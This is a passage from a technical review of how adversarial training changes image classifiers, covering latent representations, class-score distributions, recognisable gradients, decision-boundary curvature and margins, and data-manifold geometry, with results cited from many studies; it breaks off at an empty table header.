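The FGSM-trained networks lost less accuracy under both attacks and also had the smaller displacement. Across all 45 combinations of defence, attack and strength, no adversarially trained network had a larger displacement than the standard one, so their representations were at least as stable.

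These networks had two small hidden layers and were trained on 1,000 images. Their single-step training differs from both PGD training and TRADES. The three-dimensional embedding can also exaggerate the disorder. In one test of the standard network at 16/255, an attacked image's ten nearest neighbours included its clean original 25% of the time in the embedding, but 87% in the 64-dimensional layer it was made from.

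### More cautious and more informative class scores

Adversarial training also changes the class scores that the last layer computes from the latent representation. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training reduced, on average, both the highest score and its lead over the second-highest. Many of the leads were close to zero after adversarial training.

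In the adversarially trained networks, images with a small confidence lead were easier to attack, as expected, and a large lead was a strong sign that an image would resist the attack. In the standard networks, the attack succeeded on every image, whatever its lead. Confidence therefore indicates robustness only after adversarial training. But the adversarially trained networks were much less accurate on clean images, at 74.0% compared with 94.5% for standard training, partly because Seguin and colleagues used weights from epoch 40.

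Standard and adversarially trained networks were also confident about different images, with the adversarially trained ones tending to be more confident about objects on plain backgrounds. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images in each class by confidence and counted those whose rank differed between two networks by more than half the list. Between standard and adversarially trained networks, 11.8% of images differed this much, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. This consistency among adversarially trained networks suggests that adversarial training leads networks to rely on similar features from one run to the next.

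### Gradients and features that people can recognise

The gradient of a standard network's class score with respect to the pixels usually looks like noise, but after adversarial training it often shows parts of the object. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) illustrate this in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* with an attack that pushes a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird towards the class "ship". As the allowed perturbation grows, the attack on a PGD-trained network turns the bird into something that looks like a ship, while the attack on a standard network leaves a noisy bird.

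They explain this by the smoothness of the network. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ δᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢ

Under the ℓ∞ limit, the worst perturbation δ moves each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, which adds ε Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ| to the loss. PGD training is therefore roughly standard training plus a penalty on the size of the gradient. The ordinary loss places the decision boundary between the classes, and the penalty smooths the network's response around each image. Helland and VanHoudnos derive a similar split for TRADES, with a stronger form of smoothing. Explicit smoothness penalties also produced recognisable changes, but the changes were less recognisable when the penalties gave less robustness.

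*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) connects the effect to the data manifold. It proves that, for small amounts of noise, a network responds less to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise if and only if its gradients point mostly along the manifold. Following such a gradient changes an image into another plausible image, which would explain why people can recognise the result.

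Helland and VanHoudnos judged their pictures by eye. They avoid the common word "interpretability" because a recognisable gradient doesn't explain how the network reached its decision. They also warn that if anyone with access to the network can generate recognisable patterns from it, an attacker may be able to learn about private training images.

The penultimate layer shows a similar change at distances far beyond ε. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) changed one image's pixels until its latent representation nearly matched that of a second, unrelated image. With a standard ResNet-50, the result still looked like the first image. With a network trained against ℓ2 attacks, the result resembled the second image, even for images from classes that were absent from training.

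When Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the pixel values could change, the robust network's representation could not get close to the target representation until the limit was much larger than the training ε. They also changed images to maximise individual components of the latent representation. In the robust network, this produced recognisable features, and maximising the same component produced the same kind of feature from different starting images. In the standard network, the results mostly looked meaningless. Two images with similar representations are thus more likely to look alike after adversarial training, although this does not make the classes easier to separate.

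### Do robust networks see categories as people do?

Such results led Engstrom and colleagues to suggest that robust networks use features closer to those of human vision. Later studies found that images designed to change an adversarially trained network's responses also changed human judgements and activity in monkeys' visual cortex. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found clear limits to this match in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

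Researchers took four robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained with three-step PGD at ε = 4/255, and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements for each picture. On pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched a person's choice 48.6–51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time.

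The average is about 50% by design, because the two classifiers always choose opposite labels and every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. None of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants. The study included only robust networks, so it doesn't show whether standard networks would have done worse. In an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that Reznik and colleagues describe, people usually agreed with the robust network when it and a standard one chose different labels.

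### Transfer to new tasks

A more practical test of a latent representation is whether it helps with a different task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained networks on ImageNet with standard training and with PGD training under ℓ2 limits, then moved them to 12 other image datasets. In one version they froze the network and trained only a new linear classifier on the penultimate layer. In the other they continued training all the weights. These are five of the results:

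| New dataset | Frozen: standard | Frozen: robust | All weights: standard | All weights: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

With frozen features, the robust networks had the higher average on all 12 datasets, though on some by only a fraction of a point. Training all the weights shrank most of these gains. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects in larger scenes.

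The robust networks' representations transferred better to other datasets, although the networks were less accurate on ImageNet. In one architecture, adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit of 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% but raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 after further training from 96.08% to 97.27%. Among networks trained at that limit, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Salman and colleagues infer that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately.

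These tests measured clean accuracy on the new tasks, not robustness. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) gives a theoretical reason robustness might carry over too. In a simple model where each image combines a few underlying features, adversarial training can lead each hidden unit to respond to only one feature. A classifier built on these units then inherits their robustness, even if it is trained only on clean images.

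The gains in transfer depend on choosing a suitable ε for each dataset. Salman and colleagues searched over several values and found that the best ℓ2 limit ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. They suspect that large limits remove fine details that some tasks need. If two classes differ only by a small amount in one pixel, a network trained to ignore changes of that size cannot tell them apart. When they removed such details by shrinking all the images to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them again, ε affected the datasets much more similarly.

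## How does adversarial training change the decision boundary?

Mądry and colleagues argue that robust classification needs a more complicated decision boundary. They illustrate this with two classes of points that a straight line separates. Once they add an ε-ball around each point (a square, in the ℓ∞ norm), the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a winding boundary keeps every square on the correct side. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) that training on adversarial examples makes the boundary flatter and more regular.

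The two claims concern different scales. Mądry and colleagues describe the boundary's path across all of pixel space, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how much it bends near individual images.

### Why both descriptions can be true

Suppose each image is a point on a plane, with three positive images, three negative images and ε = 0.4. The last column gives the heights at which a boundary can pass between each pair without touching either square.

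| Horizontal position | Height of positive image | Height of negative image | Room for the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.6 to −0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.6 to −0.1 |

A horizontal line at height 0 classifies all six images correctly, but three of them have a margin of only 0.3. No straight line avoids all the squares. A line's height at position 2 is the average of its heights at 0 and 4, so it can't be above 0.1 in the middle and below −0.1 at both ends. A robust boundary has to rise and fall again, but it can be flat beside every image and change height only in the gaps between them. A standard network's boundary could follow this horizontal line overall and still have many small ripples. It would then be simpler as a whole than the robust boundary but more curved near the images.

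Mądry and colleagues drew the decision boundary as an illustration and did not measure it. Their indirect evidence for the shape they drew is that small networks that could classify clean digits failed to learn anything useful under PGD training.

### Measuring the curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues further trained standard ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They made the examples with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. Starting from a trained network helps isolate the effect of the adversarial examples, but the procedure differs from both PGD training and TRADES.

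After this extra training, the boundary was straighter and farther from the image in two-dimensional slices through pixel space. The researchers quantified the change by measuring the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient of the loss changes as the pixels change. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in 3,072 perpendicular directions for a CIFAR-10 image.

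An exact Hessian would be misleading here. A network with ReLU units is made of linear pieces, so the second derivatives of its class scores are zero almost everywhere, however sharply the pieces meet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compared the gradients at two points a distance h apart:

Hz ≈ [∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)] / h

Here H is the Hessian and z is a direction in pixel space. The result measures how the loss curves over a small neighbourhood. On average over 100 test images, the standard networks had very high curvature in a few directions, and the extra adversarial training greatly reduced it.

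Lower curvature also changes which attacks work. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at ε = 4/255:

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

20-step PGD is a far stronger attack than single-step FGSM against the standard network. After fine-tuning, the two are only four points apart because the gradient changes little within the ε-ball, so one step goes in nearly the right direction.

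### Does flatness make a network robust?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated the loss around an image by a quadratic function. Let c be the increase in loss that would cause a misclassification, g the length of the gradient and ν the largest curvature. If the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature, the smallest change that fools the network has an ℓ2 length of

r = (g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

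With g = 1 and c = 1, the formula gives:

| Curvature ν | Smallest successful change r |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 0.25 |

Two networks can therefore have the same loss and gradient at an image, yet one can be four times easier to fool. When the gradient points in another direction, the formula gives only a lower bound. The alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

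The formula doesn't show that adversarial training works by reducing curvature, so the researchers tried to reduce curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty on ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² to the clean loss, with z in the direction of the gradient's signs. It never trains the network to label attacked images. After 20 epochs of this fine-tuning, they tested the networks with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255:

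| Network and measure | Standard | CURE | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The last column repeats the figures that Mądry and colleagues published for their narrow and wide networks, so the architectures don't match exactly. CURE still achieves most of the robustness of PGD training. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain this, because an attack that doesn't use gradients left the wide network with 44.5% accuracy, more than PGD did. However, the study predates AutoAttack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the gap between CURE and PGD training comes from effects beyond second derivatives or from imperfect settings.

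CURE also lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 14 points, so smoothing a network can reduce accuracy even without training on attacked images. *TART* (2024) offers one possible reason, citing evidence that the "excessive smoothing effect" of adversarial training strains the capacity even of networks with more weights than they need to fit the data. This would reconcile the two descriptions of the boundary, because a network that must be flat around every training image has to fit all its bends into the space between those images, which takes capacity.

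### How complicated a boundary can the networks fit?

The random-label experiments of Dong and colleagues show that large networks can learn very complex decision boundaries. When each CIFAR-10 training image gets one of ten labels at random, two similar images have different labels nine times out of ten. The boundary must then pass between most neighbouring images and still leave a margin of 8/255 around each. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES nearly achieved this.

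PGD training needed a gradual start to fit the same labels, so the network can represent such a boundary, but PGD training has difficulty finding it. Dong and colleagues proved a bound that helps explain this difficulty. Suppose that moving an image by a distance d changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by at most K·d. For two settings of the weights, the gradients of the PGD loss can then differ by up to 2εK more than those of the clean loss. This extra term doesn't shrink as the two settings get closer, so even a tiny weight update can change the gradient abruptly.

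The flatness of the loss around each image is a poor guide to how much the decision boundary winds between images. Dong and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks on several measures expected to predict how well robustness carries over to new images, including the largest curvature of the loss. Some networks trained on random labels had lower curvature than networks trained on true labels, although random labels surely require a more complicated boundary.

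Memorisation may also cause harm when the labels are correct. Some images naturally lie close to another class, and Dong and colleagues argue that full confidence in one label is wrong throughout their ε-balls. A network has to memorise such labels to fit them, and they consider this memorisation the cause of robust overfitting. As evidence, they report that robust overfitting did not occur when ε was small, and that two separately trained networks had trouble with largely the same images (a rank correlation of 0.85 between their losses).

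Their remedy, temporal ensembling (TE), penalises a network for departing from the running average of its own past predictions, which discourages it from becoming fully confident about difficult images. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results at the end of training were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.82% | 41.84% |
| PGD training with TE | 82.79% | 49.62% |
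| TRADES | 82.48% | 46.80% |
| TRADES with TE | 83.97% | 49.20% |

Reducing memorisation improved robustness under both PGD and TRADES training, but it improved clean accuracy only under TRADES. If memorising difficult images does make the boundary needlessly complicated, this seems to reduce mainly robust accuracy under PGD training.

### How can a larger margin cost clean accuracy?

Widening the margin beyond ε does not reduce the boundary error any further, but it can make the network misclassify images of another class. For example, if ε = 8/255, the boundary must be more than 8/255 away from a photograph of a cat in the direction of an attack. If the nearest real dogs in that direction are 18/255 away, a boundary at 12/255 classifies both the cat and the dogs correctly. If training pushes the boundary out to 25/255, the cat is no more robust to attacks within ε, and the network labels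 the dogs between 18/255 and 25/255 as cats.

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training increases the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, which hurts accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same problem and proposes training for moderate margins instead.

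Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's solution, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds training images beyond the ε-ball with deliberately "wrong" labels. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT as TRADES with one more loss term. If the attack changes an image x by δ, HAT also creates a helper image x + 2δ. *HALO* (2025) explains that the helper's label is the class that a separate standard network gives to x + δ. In the example, the attack moves the cat to 8, where the standard network classifies it as a dog. The helper at 16 therefore gets the label "dog", which encourages the network being trained to keep its boundary between 8 and 16.

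Published results for ResNet-18 allow a rough comparison. The HAT result for CIFAR-10 comes from *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023), and the other results come from *Robust Alignment*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026).

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 56.56% / 25.02% |
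| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 55.39% / 24.51% |
| HAT | 84.90% / 49.08% | 59.19% / 23.75% |

HAT has the highest clean accuracy on both datasets. Its robust accuracy is also the highest on CIFAR-10 but the lowest on CIFAR-100. Differences in training recipes could explain a point or two, but the gain of four to five points in clean accuracy over TRADES suggests that some of the margin was unnecessary. Excess margin probably explains only part of the loss in clean accuracy, since a standard ResNet-18 reaches about 94% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

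### Do margins grow for every image?

One study appears to show that adversarial training can shrink margins. In *Not So Robust after All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024) used DeepFool to estimate the average ℓ2 distance from CIFAR-10 images to the decision boundary:

| Training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.179 | 0.17 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 attacks | 0.659 | 1.373 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ attacks | 0.102 | 1.18 |

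The paper concludes that ℓ∞ adversarial training brings latent representations closer to the boundary, but its table doesn't support such a general claim. DeepFool changes pixels, so the distances in the table are in pixel space, not latent space. Also, the distance fell only for ResNet-18, while for ResNet-50 it rose about sevenfold.

The ResNet-18 result is odd in other ways. The network kept 57% accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack, compared with 7% for the standard network, which is hard to reconcile with a smaller margin. Garaev and colleagues note this conflict and question whether the popular way of testing robustness is reliable. The network's clean accuracy was also 94%, far above the 80–87% typical of ℓ∞ adversarial training at the usual perturbation limit. Its training used five attack steps, compared with 20 for the ResNet-50.

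Individual margins can also change in opposite directions, which an average doesn't show. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) tracked how fast the boundary moves relative to each image during training, and found that adversarial training moves it away from some vulnerable images while moving it closer to others. According to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019), standard training increases the smallest margins, which helps accuracy, but reduces the average margin, which hurts robustness. A network can therefore have margins that are too wide in some places and too narrow in others.

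### Do images near the boundary need strong attacks?

Researchers disagree about how to train on images that are close to the boundary. GAIRAT and a related method, MAIL, give these images more weight, on the grounds that they are the most vulnerable. HAT and MMA, which adjusts ε for each image, relax the training requirements for them. Wang and colleagues tested how much these images matter by changing the strength of the attack on them during training.

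One experiment used PGD training at ε = 8/255 on a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs of CIFAR-10, but left images unperturbed if the network already misclassified them. The correctly classified images were divided into boundary samples, whose predicted class an attack of only ε/10 (0.8/255) can change, and non-boundary samples, which are all the others. Separate runs reduced the perturbation for one group to ε/10 or zero and kept the full attack for the other.

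| Group with weaker perturbations | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary samples | Almost unchanged | Can rise, if the perturbation is suitable |
| Non-boundary samples | Falls sharply | Not the main finding |

Wang and colleagues infer that fully perturbed boundary samples contain no pattern that the network can learn and apply to new images. They think these samples only create small "fragmented robust domains" embedded in one another, which complicate the boundary and lower clean accuracy without making the network more robust. Their training method, RAAT, therefore uses the weaker attack on boundary samples.

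The experiment shows that full-strength attacks on these images are largely unnecessary, but it doesn't establish why. Wang and colleagues did not count the fragments or measure the boundary's shape. They also don't report the number of boundary samples, and a small group would have little influence whatever its role. Their ordinary PGD-trained ResNet-18 allows a rough estimate. Its accuracy falls from 82.9% on clean test images to 51.8% under ten-step PGD, so if accuracy fell evenly as the attack grew, an attack of ε/10 would flip only about 3% of images. The share among training images may differ, especially early in training. A fairer comparison would weaken the attack on an equal number of randomly chosen non-boundary samples.

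Wang and colleagues define a boundary sample by the network's current predictions, so an image can leave the group as training moves the boundary away from it, and then receive the full attack. If this happens often, the experiment mostly delays strong attacks on difficult images rather than removing them.

### Are the remaining failures a problem of the boundary?

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, an earlier study with the same first author, reports that after PGD training, a 20-step PGD attack changed the network's class scores less for images that fooled the network than for those it still classified correctly, the opposite of what one would expect. The study measured the mean squared difference between the class scores of each clean CIFAR-10 image and its perturbed copy, again with a ResNet-18. After standard training, random noise changed the scores more for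 images that the network then misclassified than for those it got right. Training on random noise narrowed this gap.

The researchers conclude that the network has learned to respond consistently to these images, but that the decision boundary is too close to them. They argue that the training objective is responsible, because pushing the network to ignore perturbations removes the information that could have moved the boundary to a better position.

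The boundary is plausibly close, but the measurement would look much the same without excessive learning. Suppose the correct class's score leads by 0.5 for one image and by 5 for another. An attack that cuts the first lead by 1 and the second by 3 fools the network only on the first image, even though that image's scores changed less. Seguin and colleagues also found that images with small leads are the easiest to attack after adversarial training.

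The failure group also seems to include images that the network mislabels without any attack, since the researchers sorted images only by the label of the perturbed copy. Such images would make up about a third of all failures in Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18. An attack doesn't need to change their scores, so they could lower the group's average score change. A better test of whether PGD training has made the network too insensitive to perturbations would compare only images that the network classifies correctly when clean, and match them by their initial lead.

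## Do the training perturbations leave the data manifold, and does it matter?

PGD training and TRADES limit the size of a perturbation but not its direction. A perturbation can move an image along the data manifold to another plausible image, or off the manifold to something that only resembles a plausible image. When researchers know the manifold exactly, they find that ordinary attacks mostly leave it, and many of these researchers suspect that training on such off-manifold images helps explain the loss of clean accuracy. The evidence from photographs is weaker, partly because almost any small change to the pixels moves an image off a low-dimensional manifold.

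### Tangent and normal directions

A circle of radius 1, centred on the origin of a plane, can serve as a simple data manifold. At the point (1, 0), the tangent direction, which runs along the circle, is vertical, and the normal direction, which points straight away from the circle, is horizontal. Moving 0.1 vertically leads to (1, 0.1), which is only about 0.005 from the circle, while moving 0.1 horizontally leads to (1.1, 0), which is 0.1 from it. Any other small change has a part in each direction. For example, (0.03, 0.04) has a normal part of 0.03 and a tangent part of 0.04.

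A k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space has k tangent directions and d − k normal directions, and d − k is called its codimension. If the CIFAR-10 manifold has 26 dimensions, the upper end of Pope and colleagues' estimated range, its codimension is 3,046.

A random change to the pixels is equally likely to point in any direction, so the part of it tangent to the manifold is typically about √(26/3072), or 9%, of its total length. A perturbation can therefore be almost perpendicular to the manifold even if the attack is not biased towards leaving it. Showing such a bias requires comparing the attack's perturbations with random ones.

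### Why balls around the training images may not be enough

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that high codimension makes adversarial training inefficient. A robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the manifold, a region they call a tube, but adversarial training only uses the ε-balls around the training images. These balls can cover the whole manifold and still fill very little of the tube.

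The balls get narrower away from the manifold. At a height h above a flat manifold, a ball extends only √(ε² − h²) to each side, which is 0.14ε when h = 0.99ε. In a space with many normal directions, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface, where the balls are narrowest. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for ℓ2 distances and a small enough ε,

share of the tube covered ≤ [π^(k/2) Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · nεᵏ/V

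Here n is the number of training images, V is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a two-dimensional manifold, the right side simplifies to 2πnε²/(dV).

One of their test datasets consists of two parallel 20-by-20 squares, one per class, that are 2 apart. With ε = 1, the balls around 450 training points cover both squares completely. According to the formula, the same balls fill at most 35% of the tube in 10 dimensions, 3.5% in 100 and 0.7% in 500.

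A network trained on these points with PGD at ε = 1 still misclassified points under perturbations smaller than 1, and the perturbation needed to cause an error shrank as the codimension grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the same 450 points labelled all the attacked points correctly. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points made the network more robust, but it was still less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier.

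They also prove that, for two flat parallel manifolds like these, a learner that is reliable only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as a nearest-neighbour classifier, or about 1,000 times as many when k = 20. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs fewer because the region it assigns to each training point extends far in the normal directions.

These theorems assume that the classes lie on separate manifolds with a gap between them. They may also overstate how much data adversarial training needs, because they let the learner assign any label outside the balls, while a real network often gives nearby points the same label. The advantage of nearest neighbours is less clear on real images. On MNIST, attacks designed for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.5 but left the nearest-neighbour classifier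 at 78%. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled that classifier but not the network.

### Attacks on a known manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of single-step attacks on points from two concentric circles. In a plane, 88% of the perturbations were within 10° of the normal direction, and with a codimension of 500, 93% were within 10° of a normal direction. Neither result shows that attacks are biased toward leaving the manifold, because in the plane the other class lies in the normal direction, and with a codimension of 500 more than 99.9% of random directions are also within 10° of a normal direction.

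A better test is whether an attack still works when it has to stay on the manifold. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, ran this test on Squiggles, a set of computer-generated drawings of curves. The network decides whether a curve crosses itself. Each 60 by 60 pixel image is generated from a list of 1,200 numbers, and a program computes its correct label. An attack can keep the image on the manifold by changing those numbers instead of the pixels. The program can then check whether the true label has changed.

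They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these images, without adversarial training, and attacked it with PGD under an ℓ2 limit:

| Training and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard, no attack | 98.75% |
| Standard, pixel attack of size 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Standard, most effective on-manifold attack | 94.8% |
| With random pixel noise, pixel attack of size 0.15 | 92.84% |

Keeping the attack on the manifold cut the error rate from 87.1% to 5.2%. The 5.2% is for the most effective of the nine on-manifold attack sizes tried. Larger attacks did not work better, because a large change often alters the true label or makes the curve easier to classify.

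The last row tests the same idea by using training noise to thicken the manifold. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, 32 times the size of the attack, so the thickened manifold included the attacked images. The error rate fell by 92%, to 7.2%. This result is harder to interpret because noise may also help by making the network smoother.

The remaining errors were mostly on difficult images. Among the images that the network misclassified without any attack, 53% were very close to the true boundary between the classes, compared with 6% of all images. Errors under on-manifold attacks also tended to be near this boundary, as did the noise-trained network's errors under pixel attacks. But pixel attacks on the standard network succeeded on both easy and difficult images.

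The experiment is strong evidence that leaving the manifold makes attacks much more effective, but it did not test PGD training or TRADES. It also used far more images than any ordinary dataset provides. With about 33,000 training images, clean accuracy was only 89.35%. Training with noise was also a weaker defence at higher resolution. On 120 × 120 pixel images, an attack with the same average change per pixel lowered the network's accuracy to 88.52%.

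Adversarial examples can also lie on the data manifold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) studied two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and found adversarial examples on the spheres. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that the training points covered these spheres too thinly. These on-manifold errors look much like ordinary mistakes on new data.

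### On-manifold robustness and clean accuracy

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this link directly. They made a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. They knew this dataset's manifold exactly, and they estimated the manifolds of three other image datasets with a separate image generator for each class.

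Projecting attacked letters back onto the manifold nearly always recovered the original image, so the perturbations were almost perpendicular to the manifold. Random noise would have given a similar result, because the letters can vary in only about six ways while each image has 784 pixel values.

Their experiments with different training set sizes are more informative. As the training set grew from 250 images to 40,000, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, but pixel attacks on networks with standard training succeeded about as often at every size. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, since an on-manifold adversarial example is a possible real image that the network gets wrong. Robustness to ordinary pixel attacks is a separate property, which more data alone doesn't provide.

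Training on on-manifold adversarial examples improved clean accuracy on the letters, especially when there were few training images. Training on ordinary adversarial examples lowered it, and the network needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the clean accuracy of standard training. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the perturbations tending to leave the manifold, so that the network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns as well as the letters, which is a harder task. Half of each training batch was clean, unlike in PGD training, so PGD training may lower clean accuracy by a different amount.

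These results support the manifold conjecture, which holds that off-manifold examples make a network more robust while on-manifold examples improve its clean accuracy. As expected, combining the two kinds of example gave higher clean accuracy and lower robustness than ordinary adversarial training alone.

The direction of a perturbation may also affect whether defending against it reduces accuracy. Tanner et al. (2025), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, find that in a model of linear classifiers, the classifier can be defended against perturbations in some directions without losing accuracy.

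### A test through the layers of vision models

In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) use the conjecture to explain why vision models gain robustness but lose clean accuracy. They argue that attacks leave the manifold more often when the data has few dimensions compared with the space around it.

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version titled *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, describe the measurements. They took three vision models, two transformers (ViT and DeiT) and a convolutional network (VGG-13), and did the following at each layer on CIFAR-10:

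1. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the representations from nearest-neighbour distances and divided it by the size of the layer.
2. They approximated the manifold by the flat subspace in which the representations of training images vary most.
3. They measured how far the representations of attacked images lay from that subspace.

The relative intrinsic dimension was low in the early layers and rose with depth. Attacked images were farthest from the subspace in the early layers, as expected under the conjecture. The distance peaked at the first layer in VGG-13 and slightly later in the transformers. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the later peak to the use of a single summary vector, which takes several layers to reflect a change in the image.

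They then trained a ViT adversarially by perturbing only the last layer, where attacks should be less off-manifold. The network was about as robust as with standard training, while perturbing the input made it more robust.

This fits the conjecture but doesn't isolate the effect of direction. Perturbing the last layer also doesn't train the earlier layers to resist changes to the pixels, so it could fail regardless of the perturbations' direction. The comparison reports only robust accuracy, so it doesn't test whether on-manifold examples improve clean accuracy in vision models. Finally, the distances partly reflect the number of available directions, because when representations occupy few of a layer's dimensions, even random changes mostly fall outside those dimensions.

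### The dimpled manifold account

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that the decision boundary runs almost parallel to the data manifold and very close to it, rather than cutting across it between the classes. In this model, training first brings the boundary close to the manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples that pass below the images of one class and above those of the other. A short step up or down from the manifold is therefore enough to cross the boundary.

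According to Shamir and colleagues, adversarial training mainly makes these dimples deeper. Suppose images lie along a horizontal line, with neighbours of opposite classes a distance of 1 apart. If the boundary passes 0.05 below one image and 0.05 above the next, it rises by 0.1 between them. To resist vertical perturbations of 0.3, it has to rise by more than 0.6 over the same distance. This sharper turn may leave small clusters of test images on the wrong side of the boundary, which would lower clean accuracy.

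The account also predicts that deeper dimples make off-manifold perturbations less effective, so attacks on robust networks should have a larger on-manifold part. This would help explain why gradients become more recognisable after adversarial training. In the Squiggles experiment, attacks on the noise-trained network looked more meaningful, but most of their effect still came from the off-manifold part.

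Shamir and colleagues could draw the two phases only for small networks in two and three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they tracked the average distance between test images and the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits their account but doesn't show whether the boundary runs parallel to the manifold.

They also measured attacks on standard networks, estimating the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The table compares their results with those expected if the network's scores were roughly linear near each image and the attack were equally likely to point in any direction. For a manifold with k of n dimensions, the on-manifold part would then produce k/n of the attack's effect, and an attack confined to the manifold would have to be √(n/k) times as large to have the same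 effect.

| Dataset | Manifold dimensions | On-manifold share of the effect: measured / no preference | Size of on-manifold attack relative to an unrestricted one: measured / no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
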